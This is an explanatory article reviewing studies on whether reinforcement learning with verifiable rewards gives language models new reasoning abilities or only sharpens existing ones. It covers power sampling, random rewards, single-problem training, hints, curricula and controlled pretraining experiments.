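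Computing the power distribution directly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two answers at a time. The model writes the first block of an answer. The algorithm then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and chooses between the two versions. If the base model writes the replacement at its normal temperature, the algorithm accepts it with probability

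min(1, (p(new) / p(old))^(α−1))

With α = 4, a more probable version always replaces the old one, and a version half as probable replaces it one time in eight. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block, and later rewrites can reach back to the beginning. With 16 blocks, this takes more than 40 times as many tokens as writing the answer once, but it needs no answer key.

Karan and Du tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which was already tuned. Power sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500 and sometimes beat it on programming problems and general requests, though the GRPO models had been trained on maths. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that draws from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster. The faster sampler did at least as well as the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

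A later test was much less favourable to power sampling. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with reinforcement learning on newer models, with the same limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The table shows pass@1 in per cent.

| Benchmark and base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
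| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME, it improved one result out of four, and taking the most probable token at each step gave almost the same score in that case (13.3%).

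The sampler may be partly to blame. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that the original algorithm is slow to reach its target distribution because most of its rewrites are at positions where the next token is nearly certain. But a better sampler might not help on AIME. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, power sampling raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text has a high probability because it is easy to predict, so an exact sampler might produce even more of it.

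### Random rewards

Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random or incorrect rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

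It is puzzling that random rewards have any effect. Good and bad samples are equally likely to get a positive advantage, so the updates should cancel out on average.

One explanation is clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the current probability. A token at 1% reaches the limit when it rises to 1.2%, but a token at 90% would have to rise to 108%, which is impossible. Updates from random rewards would therefore tend to favour tokens that were already likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, this would strengthen an existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which helps on maths problems. However, *Checking the Checkers* also cites a study that found this bias too small to carry a learning signal.

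Another explanation is that the model saw the test problems during pretraining, which is known as contamination. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), training on spurious rewards switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. If so, the training raised scores without adding new information, but those gains are not evidence about reasoning.

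Contamination can't explain everything, though, and the effect isn't limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an intermediate version of OLMo-2 with random rewards and replaced the training problems with random tokens, leaving only the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither the prompts nor the rewards contained anything about how to solve the test problems, so this is strong evidence that a large gain can come from abilities the model already had.

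### One problem, or no reward at all

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the reward but reduced the training set to a single problem. They copied it 128 times to fill each batch and drew eight samples per copy. Training on the best problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, which matched the score from training on 1,209 problems.

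One of the problems that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already do every step except the last, taking the cube root of 2,048, which it didn't do reliably. The answer key was slightly wrong, giving 12.8 when the root is about 12.7. Late in training, the model's solutions to this problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the right calculation. Its answers to the test problems stayed readable, though, and it still scored 74% on MATH-500.

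Wang and colleagues then changed the answer that earned the reward. The scores below are the best that each run reached.

| What training rewarded | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 |
| 12.8, the original label | 74.8 |
| 12.7, the correct answer | 73.4 |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0 |
| A large wrong number the model never gives | 64.4 |
| No answer, only a bonus for more varied output | 63.4 |

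More than 27 of the 39 points gained with the original label therefore did not require rewarding any answer. Rewarding a wrong answer that the model could learn to give was worse than rewarding nothing.

The results on other models were less striking. Training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average across six maths benchmarks from 17.5% to 19.0%, but even the full set raised it only to 19.8%. The size of the training set mattered more for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose score on AMC 2023 rose from 60.9% to 71.6% with one problem and to 80.6% with the full set.

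The bonus for varied output raises entropy, whereas entropy minimisation trains a model to be more certain of its own output, without an answer key. Karan and Du mention earlier work that used low entropy or high confidence as the reward. In theory, rewarding certainty is the simplest form of sharpening. But the bonus for varied output also raised scores, so a gain from training without labels doesn't have to come from greater certainty.

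Rewarding a model for answers it already prefers also tends to stop working. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trained a model with GRPO, using the majority vote among its samples in place of the answer key. Performance rose at first, then fell sharply as the votes became less accurate and training reinforced the errors. Leaving out problems where the majority answer was wrong kept training stable, but finding those problems requires the answer key.

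### How much of the gain is formatting

Many of these substitutes may work by fixing how a model presents its answers. On one MATH-500 equation, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeated "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better formatting explains much of the improvement from training on some of their single problems and on the full training set. Training on the sail problem, however, gave a clear gain beyond formatting.

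Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, separated gains in formatting from gains in correctness in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their strict score required a correct answer inside the markers that training had rewarded, while their lenient score accepted a correct answer in any form. A short GRPO run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 2,000 steps of training, starting where progress had seemed to stop, raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that formatting can't explain.

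They also showed an untrained model a few worked examples in the prompt. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the same as the 76.0% after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, which is harder, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, which reached 61.4%.

Formatting may also help explain why power sampling looked so much better in the first study than in the second. Wang and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models Karan and Du used, at 51.0% on MATH-500 before training. The Qwen3 models in the later test started above 70%, so they probably had fewer easy gains left.

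### A few choices the base model would not make

Power sampling can't reproduce the gain on AIME, which leaves open what reinforcement learning added. Zhang and colleagues tested this by generating answers with both the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B. At each step, both models computed their most likely next token. If the two tokens matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual. Otherwise, the trained model supplied its most likely token.

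The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens. On 120 AIME problems, pass@1 rose from 10.0% for the base model alone to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution when the trained model chose a few of the tokens.

The first of those decisions was always to begin with the word "Alright". Forcing only this opening on the base model raised pass@1 to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain. Keeping the opening and then using the base model's most likely token wherever the base and trained models disagreed gave 14.7%. The rest of the improvement depended on the trained model's later choices, which by definition were not the base model's most likely tokens.

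Power sampling and confidence rewards favour choices that are already likely under the base model. Correct verdicts from a verifier can also make a less likely choice more common if it leads to right answers. Both count as sharpening if the base model could already have reached the solution with enough samples, but with a verifier the model has also learned which of its options work.

The combined model also kept more variety. Within 256 samples, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Running both models at every step takes too much compute for ordinary use, but the result suggests that much of the accuracy gain is possible without the usual loss of coverage.

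### New features inside the model

Another way to look for something new is to examine the network itself. At each token, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that tends to appear in recognisable contexts, such as the start of a step in a calculation. Researchers find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Du and colleagues used a dictionary of 12,288 features, with 32 active at once.

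*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B over 58 steps of GRPO. It scored each feature by how much more strongly it responded to words associated with reasoning than to other words. Many features that already scored high became stronger. Another 13 started near zero and rose steadily, and the paper interprets these as reasoning behaviour that training built from scratch.

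The evidence doesn't fully support that interpretation. One of the 13 features responds to the stock phrase that introduces a final answer, another to "we can write", and another to verbs such as "test" and "start". A base model can already write all of these. A score near zero also means only that a feature had no special link to reasoning words. The feature may still have been active elsewhere. The dictionary came from the model at the end of training, so it was best suited to describing that model.

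The same study's results are a good reason not to equate new features with new abilities. Training only on the hardest problems produced 35 features that didn't emerge with easier ones, compared with four for medium problems. But the model trained on the hardest problems averaged 31.9% across five maths benchmarks, barely above the base model's 30.9%, while the one trained on medium problems reached 38.1%.

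Other studies find that reinforcement learning changes relatively little inside a model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared base, fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of two Qwen models, and found far fewer features specific to the reinforcement-trained version than to the fine-tuned one. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found a similar contrast in attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They called a head "emergent" if it became important for a task after training, although the head itself existed before. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuning added many emergent heads, most of which lasted. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added few, and these appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated, although in a small Llama model GRPO eventually added many more.

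Switching off emergent heads, the attention heads that became active during training, lowered a distilled 1.5B model's AIME 2025 score from 26.6% to 16.6% but raised the 7B version's AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%, a difference of four problems. A head can therefore become active during training without making the model better at the task.

Du and colleagues tested whether particular features caused the gains by adding them to the base model's activations and removing them from the trained model's. Adding the formatting features that training had strengthened was enough for the base model to match the strict score of the short GRPO run. Removing a small set of arithmetic features from the trained model lowered its lenient score on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features made almost no difference. But adding the arithmetic features to the base model gained at most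 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The base model already had these features, but they faded as it wrote, whereas they stayed active throughout the trained model's solution.

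## Training on problems the model never solves

The substitutes for ordinary training did best on problems the base model could already solve some of the time. Problems it never solves are a stricter test of whether training creates new abilities, because the model produces no correct answers for training to reinforce.

*What Broke & Why* describes an extreme case of this exploration bottleneck. The task was so far beyond the base model that the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

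Ordinary training sets contain many problems that a model fails on every attempt. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) drew 32 samples for each of about 14,000 maths problems. A 1.5B model failed every time on 46.6% of them, and an 8B model on 25.8%. For stronger models, many problems can instead be too easy. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 78,000 maths problems with eight samples each. It failed every time on 6.3% and had mixed results on 12.2%. It solved the rest every time, so most of the set gave no learning signal.

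### What "never" means

A model may fail a problem only because it runs out of tokens. When Lu and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens on a harder subset of these problems, the share it failed in all eight samples fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. About two-thirds of the problems that had seemed unsolvable became solvable without any training.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, used a stricter test. They collected 256 maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an already tuned model, had failed to solve in any of 128 samples of up to 32,000 tokens. When they tested the model again, it solved 7.4% of these problems within 16 samples, so some of the original failures were probably bad luck.

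### More samples and more randomness

Plain reinforcement learning on POPE's hard problems produced a correct sample for only about 6% of them. Drawing more samples helps little when successes are very rare. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, going from eight samples to 64 takes eight times the compute but raises the chance of a success only from 0.08% to 0.64%.

In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on a standard maths set. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 45.4% with eight training samples per problem to 48.7% with 32, but fell to 45.1% with 64. Guo and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in 32 samples. Increasing the number of training samples from eight to 16 raised their 1.5B model's average pass@32 from 44.8% to 50.7%, but lowered their 8B model's from 62.8% to 58.9%.

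Making the samples more random didn't help either. Qu and colleagues tried a bonus for higher entropy and, in separate runs, a looser limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. Neither made noticeably more problems solvable than plain training did, and in both cases the model's output grew steadily more random. A long solution needs thousands of sensible tokens in a row, so adding randomness at every token probably ruins more solutions than it produces.

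They also tried rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in k samples. This did worse than the ordinary reward, and results declined as k grew. Like the ordinary reward, this one is zero if all k samples fail.

### Learning from failures alone

The failed samples might contain useful information. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked at the failures that come just before a model first solves a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps and compared its failures on problems it soon solved with those on problems that stayed unsolved.

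Their measure starts from the entropy at each token, converted into an effective number of options. Four equally likely tokens count as four options, for example. They then compute

early uncertainty = average options in the first 20% of the answer / average options in the whole answer

The model tended to be more uncertain early on in failures that preceded a first success. It was still considering different ways to begin, whereas on problems that stayed unsolved it settled on one sooner. The difference is real but small. In a separate test on programming problems, a similar measure ranked a problem the model would soon solve above one that stayed unsolved about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

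Many first successes also don't last. Zhu and colleagues restarted training several times from the same point and drew 64 samples per problem. In the set of runs they call good, an average of 120 training problems went from no successes to at least one, while 116 went from at least one to none. In the other set, the averages were about 118 and 103, a larger net gain. Much of this movement could be chance.

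The measure is the basis of a training method called NAPO. When every sample in a group fails, NAPO penalises each one in proportion to its early uncertainty. The more promising failures get the largest penalties because in those cases the model has other likely openings, and the penalty shifts probability to them.

On AIME 2024, NAPO reached a pass@256 of 80.0%, compared with 70.0% for GRPO and 73.3% for the base model. On AIME 2025, NAPO reached 53.3%, GRPO 46.7% and the base model 40.0%. Each contest has 30 problems, so NAPO led GRPO by three problems in 2024 and two in 2025. On MATH-Beyond, a larger benchmark designed to be too hard for base models, NAPO scored 35.9% and GRPO 33.7%, but the base model scored highest, at 39.8%. Results on a Llama model were mixed.

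NAPO is the purest case of learning from a model's own samples because it uses only the model's failures and the verdict that they are wrong. It seems to preserve more coverage than GRPO, but there is little evidence that it adds any.

### Partial credit in an invented language

Sun and colleagues report the clearest case of a model learning to solve problems that had seemed too hard for it. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In their version, the solution is a short program in a language they invented, so the language could not have been in any model's pretraining data. One kind of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot along a path that depends on that colour. Another adds a colour to the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots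 whose tape contains a given pattern, such as GGRBB, and reject all others.

The base model, again Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the HAS puzzles with 128 samples per puzzle. Ordinary GRPO on 742 training puzzles made no progress because no program passed all its tests.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The score improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Partial credit can reward wrong programs, since a factory that accepts every robot passes every test where accepting is right. But this training left the model able to write an occasional program that was fully correct.

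Sun and colleagues then switched back to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it jumped to nearly 100%, and the trained model could also solve the 100 held-out puzzles. They call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period in which a model seems to learn nothing.

The long wait makes sense given the number of samples. Each step drew 16 samples for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total. At a success rate of 0.01%, 450 steps would produce about 35 correct programs. Since all HAS puzzles need much the same method, each success on one puzzle could help with all the others.

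Failing one puzzle 128 times is weak evidence that the model can't solve it, by the standards of the problem-by-problem counts. But failures can be added up across a family of puzzles that share a method. If the base model failed 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times in total, and its average success rate is unlikely to be above about 0.02%. A rise from that rate to nearly 100% is closer to a new ability, in the sense of reach, than anything in the problem-by-problem counts.

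It is harder to say whether the idea was new to the model, because tracking how much of a pattern has appeared so far is a standard exercise in computer science. The model may have known the idea but been unable to express it in an unfamiliar language.

Training with partial credit is still learning from the model's own samples, because the model wrote every program it learned from. The test cases were already part of the verifier, and partial credit only made its feedback more detailed.

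The same sudden jump appeared when Sun and colleagues trained a 14B model from another family. The recipe failed on PREPEND, a harder set of puzzles. The partial score rose a little and stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. They also tried to make the jump on HAS happen sooner. Reusing earlier successes in later training did so but slowed improvement after the jump. Adding feedback on failed test cases in the middle of an answer also made the jump happen sooner, but training became less stable and the model often repeated its original mistake.

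### How far the skill carried over

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different task, writing programs that simulate a bouncing ball. They trained the model on 6,000 basic problems covering six skills, such as handling gravity or a rotating container. The base model occasionally solved some of these problems, so they used pass/fail reward from the start. The success rate stayed near zero for most of the first 200 steps, then jumped to about 70%.

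| Test after training | Programs fully correct |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Below 10% |
| Two separately trained skills combined | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion periodic | Near 0% |

The results on problems that combine skills are the most impressive, because the base model almost never solved these problems and training had covered each skill only on its own. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in code, since a program can often do it by joining two pieces of code. The model made almost no progress on problems that required noticing a new pattern.

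These results show that a skill trained with reinforcement learning can carry over to harder and combined problems. It is still unclear from them whether this holds for a skill the model started without, because the base model already had some success on the simulations and the HAS test used only more puzzles of the same kind.

### Easier problems

A developer can add easier problems instead of giving partial credit on a hard one, and hope that the skills carry over. The evidence on whether they do seems contradictory at first.

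Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a puzzle in which the model must search a graph, a network of linked points. When the base model never found a correct answer, partial rewards, incentives for variety and more precise ways of assigning credit all failed. Adding easier examples of the task to the training set, without changing the algorithm, eventually enabled the model to solve the hard version.

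Qu and colleagues found the reverse in maths. After training on their 256 hard problems alone, the model solved 32.9% of them within 16 samples. When they mixed in 256 easier problems, which the base model solved about 30% of the time, it solved 23.8% of the hard ones. They attribute this to ray interference, in which reinforcement learning keeps improving the model on problems that already produce rewards, which hinders progress on the others. In a smaller experiment that paired one hard problem with one easy one, learning sped up slightly when the two were closely related and slowed down a lot when they were unrelated.

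How closely the problems are related probably explains most of the contradiction. A small graph search uses the same procedure as a large one, but two maths problems may have nothing in common. Sun and colleagues also found that relatedness mattered in Manufactoria. They first trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model went on to master HAS almost completely after training on matching colour patterns, but made little progress on it after training on reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. The theorem on easy-to-hard training discussed earlier assumes that gains at one level carry over to the next, which was true for only some pairs of tasks in these experiments.

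In this kind of training, the model still produces the answers, but the choice of easier problems comes from outside. Whoever chooses them has to know, or find out, what skill the hard ones need.

Lu and colleagues use a stronger model as a teacher. It solves a hard problem and breaks it into simpler ones, then writes new problems that need the same steps at a difficulty the student can sometimes manage. For each of 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed, they showed it one simpler problem with a worked solution. It then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%. The model evidently had much of what it needed but had to be shown which steps to use.

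Training on the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average across eight maths benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%, compared with 67.0% after training on the best selection from the original 78,000 problems. The model learned from its own answers, but the teachers' knowledge of how to solve the hard problems shaped the questions.

### A curriculum that follows the model

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, adjusted the training problems as the model improved. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per problem to find which problems the current model solved easily, rarely or never. They selected ten that it rarely solved and ten that were slightly too hard for it, and trained the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to these. Then they used the sampling results to choose a range of problems and ran GRPO on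 them.

In tests of five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, with k from 1 to 256, plain RLVR often raised pass@k at small k but left it unchanged or lowered it at large k. On average, it lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points. The curriculum tended to raise pass@k across the whole range, and it raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, pass@256 rose from 73.6% to 88.0% with the curriculum and fell to 55.4% with plain RLVR.

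Across all five models, the base versions failed 538 problems in 256 samples per problem. The curriculum-trained versions solved 226 of those and failed 38 that the base versions had solved. Most earlier counts with many samples per problem showed more losses than gains.

For Qwen3-8B, however, plain RLVR beat the curriculum on MATH500 and AIME 2025 at both ends of the curve. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. In this study, Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of AIME 2025 within 256 samples, whereas Guo and colleagues measured 43.3% within 32 samples for Qwen3-8B-Base, the version without any tuning. Many of the starting models' answers may have been cut off by the token limit or written in the wrong format. If so, part of the gain came from fixing those problems.

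About 60 teacher solutions per model is few by the standards of distillation, but they could still have a large effect, since training on a single problem has raised scores by tens of points. The main comparison also changes the teacher's solutions, the choice of problems and the number of rounds together. It is good evidence that training can raise pass@256, but weaker evidence that a model can do this by learning only from its own samples.

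### Hints, answer options and repaired failures

A hint can direct a model's samples without solving the problem for it. Lee and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4o mini, write two short hints for each problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem". During training, each sample was generated with a randomly chosen hint or with none. The training also raised the probability of successful answers when the model was given the problem without the hint.

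With eight samples per problem, Lee and colleagues' training with hints reached an average accuracy of 48.9%, about the same as GRPO with 32 samples, using a fifth of the tokens. Random hints worked better than the ones ranked most useful. The hints therefore seem to help by making the samples more varied, and the reasoning remains the model's own. But the training wasn't restricted to unsolved problems, so the results are mainly about more efficient exploration.

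In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had failed 64 times and rewrote each as a question with four options, a question with ten options, or a fill-in-the-blank question that showed part of the answer. The model still had to write out the full answer. They fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions to the rewritten questions, then tested it on the original problems. It solved 11.1% of the originals after training on four-option questions, 15.5% after ten-option questions, and 18.9% after fill-in-the-blank questions.

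Before training, the model got 33.8% of the four-option questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, about two-thirds of its correct answers were guesses, so the training data contained many correct answers with bad reasoning. This may be why formats that were harder to guess worked better. The model had also trained on the original problems, so it may have memorised some answers. Chen and colleagues improved scores on other benchmarks only when they combined several formats. Their full method moves each problem to a harder format once the model gets at least half its samples right.

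These rewrites require the correct answer, which ordinary training already uses to check the model's answers. But showing the model that answer among four options gives it much more information than rejecting a wrong answer does.

*LatentRevise* also uses the correct answer, but to repair a failed solution without help from a stronger model. It takes the first 80% of the failed reasoning and adjusts the numbers that represent those words inside the model to make the correct answer more likely and the original ending less likely. The model then writes a new ending, and the method keeps the result only if it reaches the correct answer. This resembles rationalization in *STaR*, where the model wrote reasoning to match an answer it was given.

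When Guo and colleagues trained the 8B model only on its unsolved problems, adding repaired solutions gave an average pass@32 of 65.1%, compared with 64.4% for the base model and 62.8% for GRPO. On the full training set, training with repaired solutions reached 71.3%, compared with 68.8% for GRPO with 16 samples. The repaired solutions are largely the model's own, but they improve coverage only slightly over the strongest alternatives.

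### Starting from part of a solution

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) gives the model the opening of a correct solution, usually one that a person wrote. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening from which the base model could finish at least once. They then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without the openings. When a problem included an opening, the model trained only on what it wrote afterwards.

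The table shows pass@1 and pass@16 in per cent. HMMT is a maths competition that is usually harder than AIME.

| Training problems | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| Hard | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| Hard, half with openings | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| Hard, plus 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
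| Hard, half with openings, plus 1,000 easy | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |

Plain training on the hard problems looks better here than in the earlier 6% figure, probably partly because the final test allowed answers twice as long as in training. The openings raised pass@16, the share of problems solved within 16 samples, by another ten points. These were training problems, so the model may have memorised some answers, and the AIME and HMMT competitions are a more reliable test. When training also included 1,000 easy problems, the openings made almost no difference on AIME but raised pass@16 on HMMT by ten points.

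Training the model to imitate complete human solutions did much worse, lowering its pass@1 on AIME from 48.1% to 33.9%. Human solutions are written in a very different style from the model's own reasoning, and imitating them seems to have disrupted that reasoning.

Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with an opening helps the model even when the opening is missing because the model often goes back over the opening in its own words. When such an answer succeeds, training reinforces those early steps too, and the model becomes more likely to produce them on its own. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to anything in the opening. As they expected, it then did better on problems with openings and worse on problems without them.

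That explanation also implies that POPE is only partly a case of learning from the model's own samples. The model wrote every word it trained on, but some of the ideas came from the human-written solution, and the method works best when the model repeats those ideas.

### When training discovers something

Setlur and Kumar, who also co-wrote the POPE paper, argue that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities when answers are limited to a few thousand tokens, the training problems are narrow and the reward is only pass or fail. The easiest way to earn more reward is then to repeat whatever has already worked. To discover new solutions, they argue, a model has to chain together skills it already has, for example by attempting a solution, checking it and revising it. Models are often better at checking than at solving, so longer chains succeed more often and training makes them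 more common.

Suppose each attempt within an answer has a 5% chance of success, and the model always recognises a correct one. An answer with ten independent attempts then succeeds about 40% of the time. The base model might almost never write such a long answer, so doing so would be a new behaviour, and it would raise pass@1. But ten separate samples from the base model would contain a correct solution just as often, so no new problems would become reachable. For that to happen, later attempts have to build on what earlier ones found.

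Setlur and Kumar also report an experiment on problems that a fine-tuned model had failed to solve in 256 samples. Reinforcement learning with rewards for intermediate steps solved many of them, while training with rewards only for the final answer rarely did. This fits the Manufactoria result, where the model needed partial credit to start learning.

Other parts of the Manufactoria and bouncing-ball experiments fit less well. The HAS puzzles were an extremely narrow training set, yet the success rate jumped to nearly 100% during the pass/fail phase. The ball simulations showed a similar jump with pass/fail reward alone. Narrow problems may even have helped, because one method solved the whole family and a few early successes were enough for the model to learn to use it throughout.

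## Controlled experiments with known prior knowledge

The language of the Manufactoria puzzles was new to the model, but the method behind the solutions may not have been, and nobody can check because the model's training text isn't public. Every result on maths and code has the same weakness. When a trained model solves a problem that its base model failed a thousand times, it may have worked out a new method or recovered one from pretraining that the base model rarely used. Drawing more samples can't show which happened, because a correct solution could come from either a rare memory or a lucky discovery.

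Researchers can control what a model knows about a task before reinforcement learning begins. Some pretrain a small model from scratch on text generated by a program, while others teach an existing model made-up facts or operations under meaningless names. They can then test the model on something they know it hadn't learned beforehand.

### Word problems of known depth

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on only computer-generated word problems, totaling 10 billion tokens. Each problem starts as a graph whose links show which quantities depend on which others. A program then turns the graph into a story, for example about animals in a zoo or schools in a city. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, which ranged from 2 to 10 in the pretraining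 problems.

With 128 samples per problem, the pretrained model solved nearly all problems in that range, some of those with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none of those with 15 to 20. A sample counted as correct only if it contained every required step and the right answer. This rules out the lucky answers that made the AIME curves hard to interpret.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue then trained copies of the model with GRPO, each on 200,000 problems from a different range: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. Training on any of these ranges raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems with more operations, training on the 11–14 range consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. When the model trained on the 7–10 or 17–20 range, the reward soon stopped rising.

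The gains on problems with 15 to 20 operations are the most interesting because neither pretraining nor the training on 11 to 14 operations included problems that deep, and the base model had almost never solved one in 128 tries.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", meaning problems it usually fails but sometimes solves. Much harder problems run into the exploration bottleneck. If the model samples six answers to each of 200,000 problems, a success rate of one in a million would produce about one correct answer in the whole training set.

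### Can this reconcile the rival findings?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that the two camps tested different parts of this range. Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up on maths and code benchmarks that resemble a lot of pretraining text, while Sun and colleagues saw large gains on puzzles that resemble little of it. In the word problems, the same model shows both results, depending on the depth of the test problems.

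This probably explains part of the disagreement, but it doesn't fit all the earlier evidence. When Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad problems, pass@256 fell, even though many of the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence and it had plenty of room to improve. One likely difference is that the word problems all use the same few operations, while olympiad problems are less closely related.

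A second objection is that a deeper word problem is mostly a longer one. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, argue that longer chains of the same few operations extend an old skill rather than create a new one. Park and colleagues likewise warn that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems. Their number puzzles show both. Training carried over to puzzles with more numbers, but success also depended on the shape of the calculation.

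### How much a model must already know

In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested whether reasoning learned in one setting, such as a zoo, carries over to another, such as a school. Pretraining covered problems of every depth from 2 to 20 operations in the first setting (A), but only two-operation problems in the second (B). They varied the share of B problems in the pretraining text, then ran the same reinforcement learning on an equal mixture of A and B problems at all depths.

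When B made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to reason in that setting. At 1%, it worked even for B problems with 20 operations and raised pass@128 by up to 60 points. The model evidently needed some familiarity with B's vocabulary and basic relations before it could apply the longer reasoning it had learned from A.

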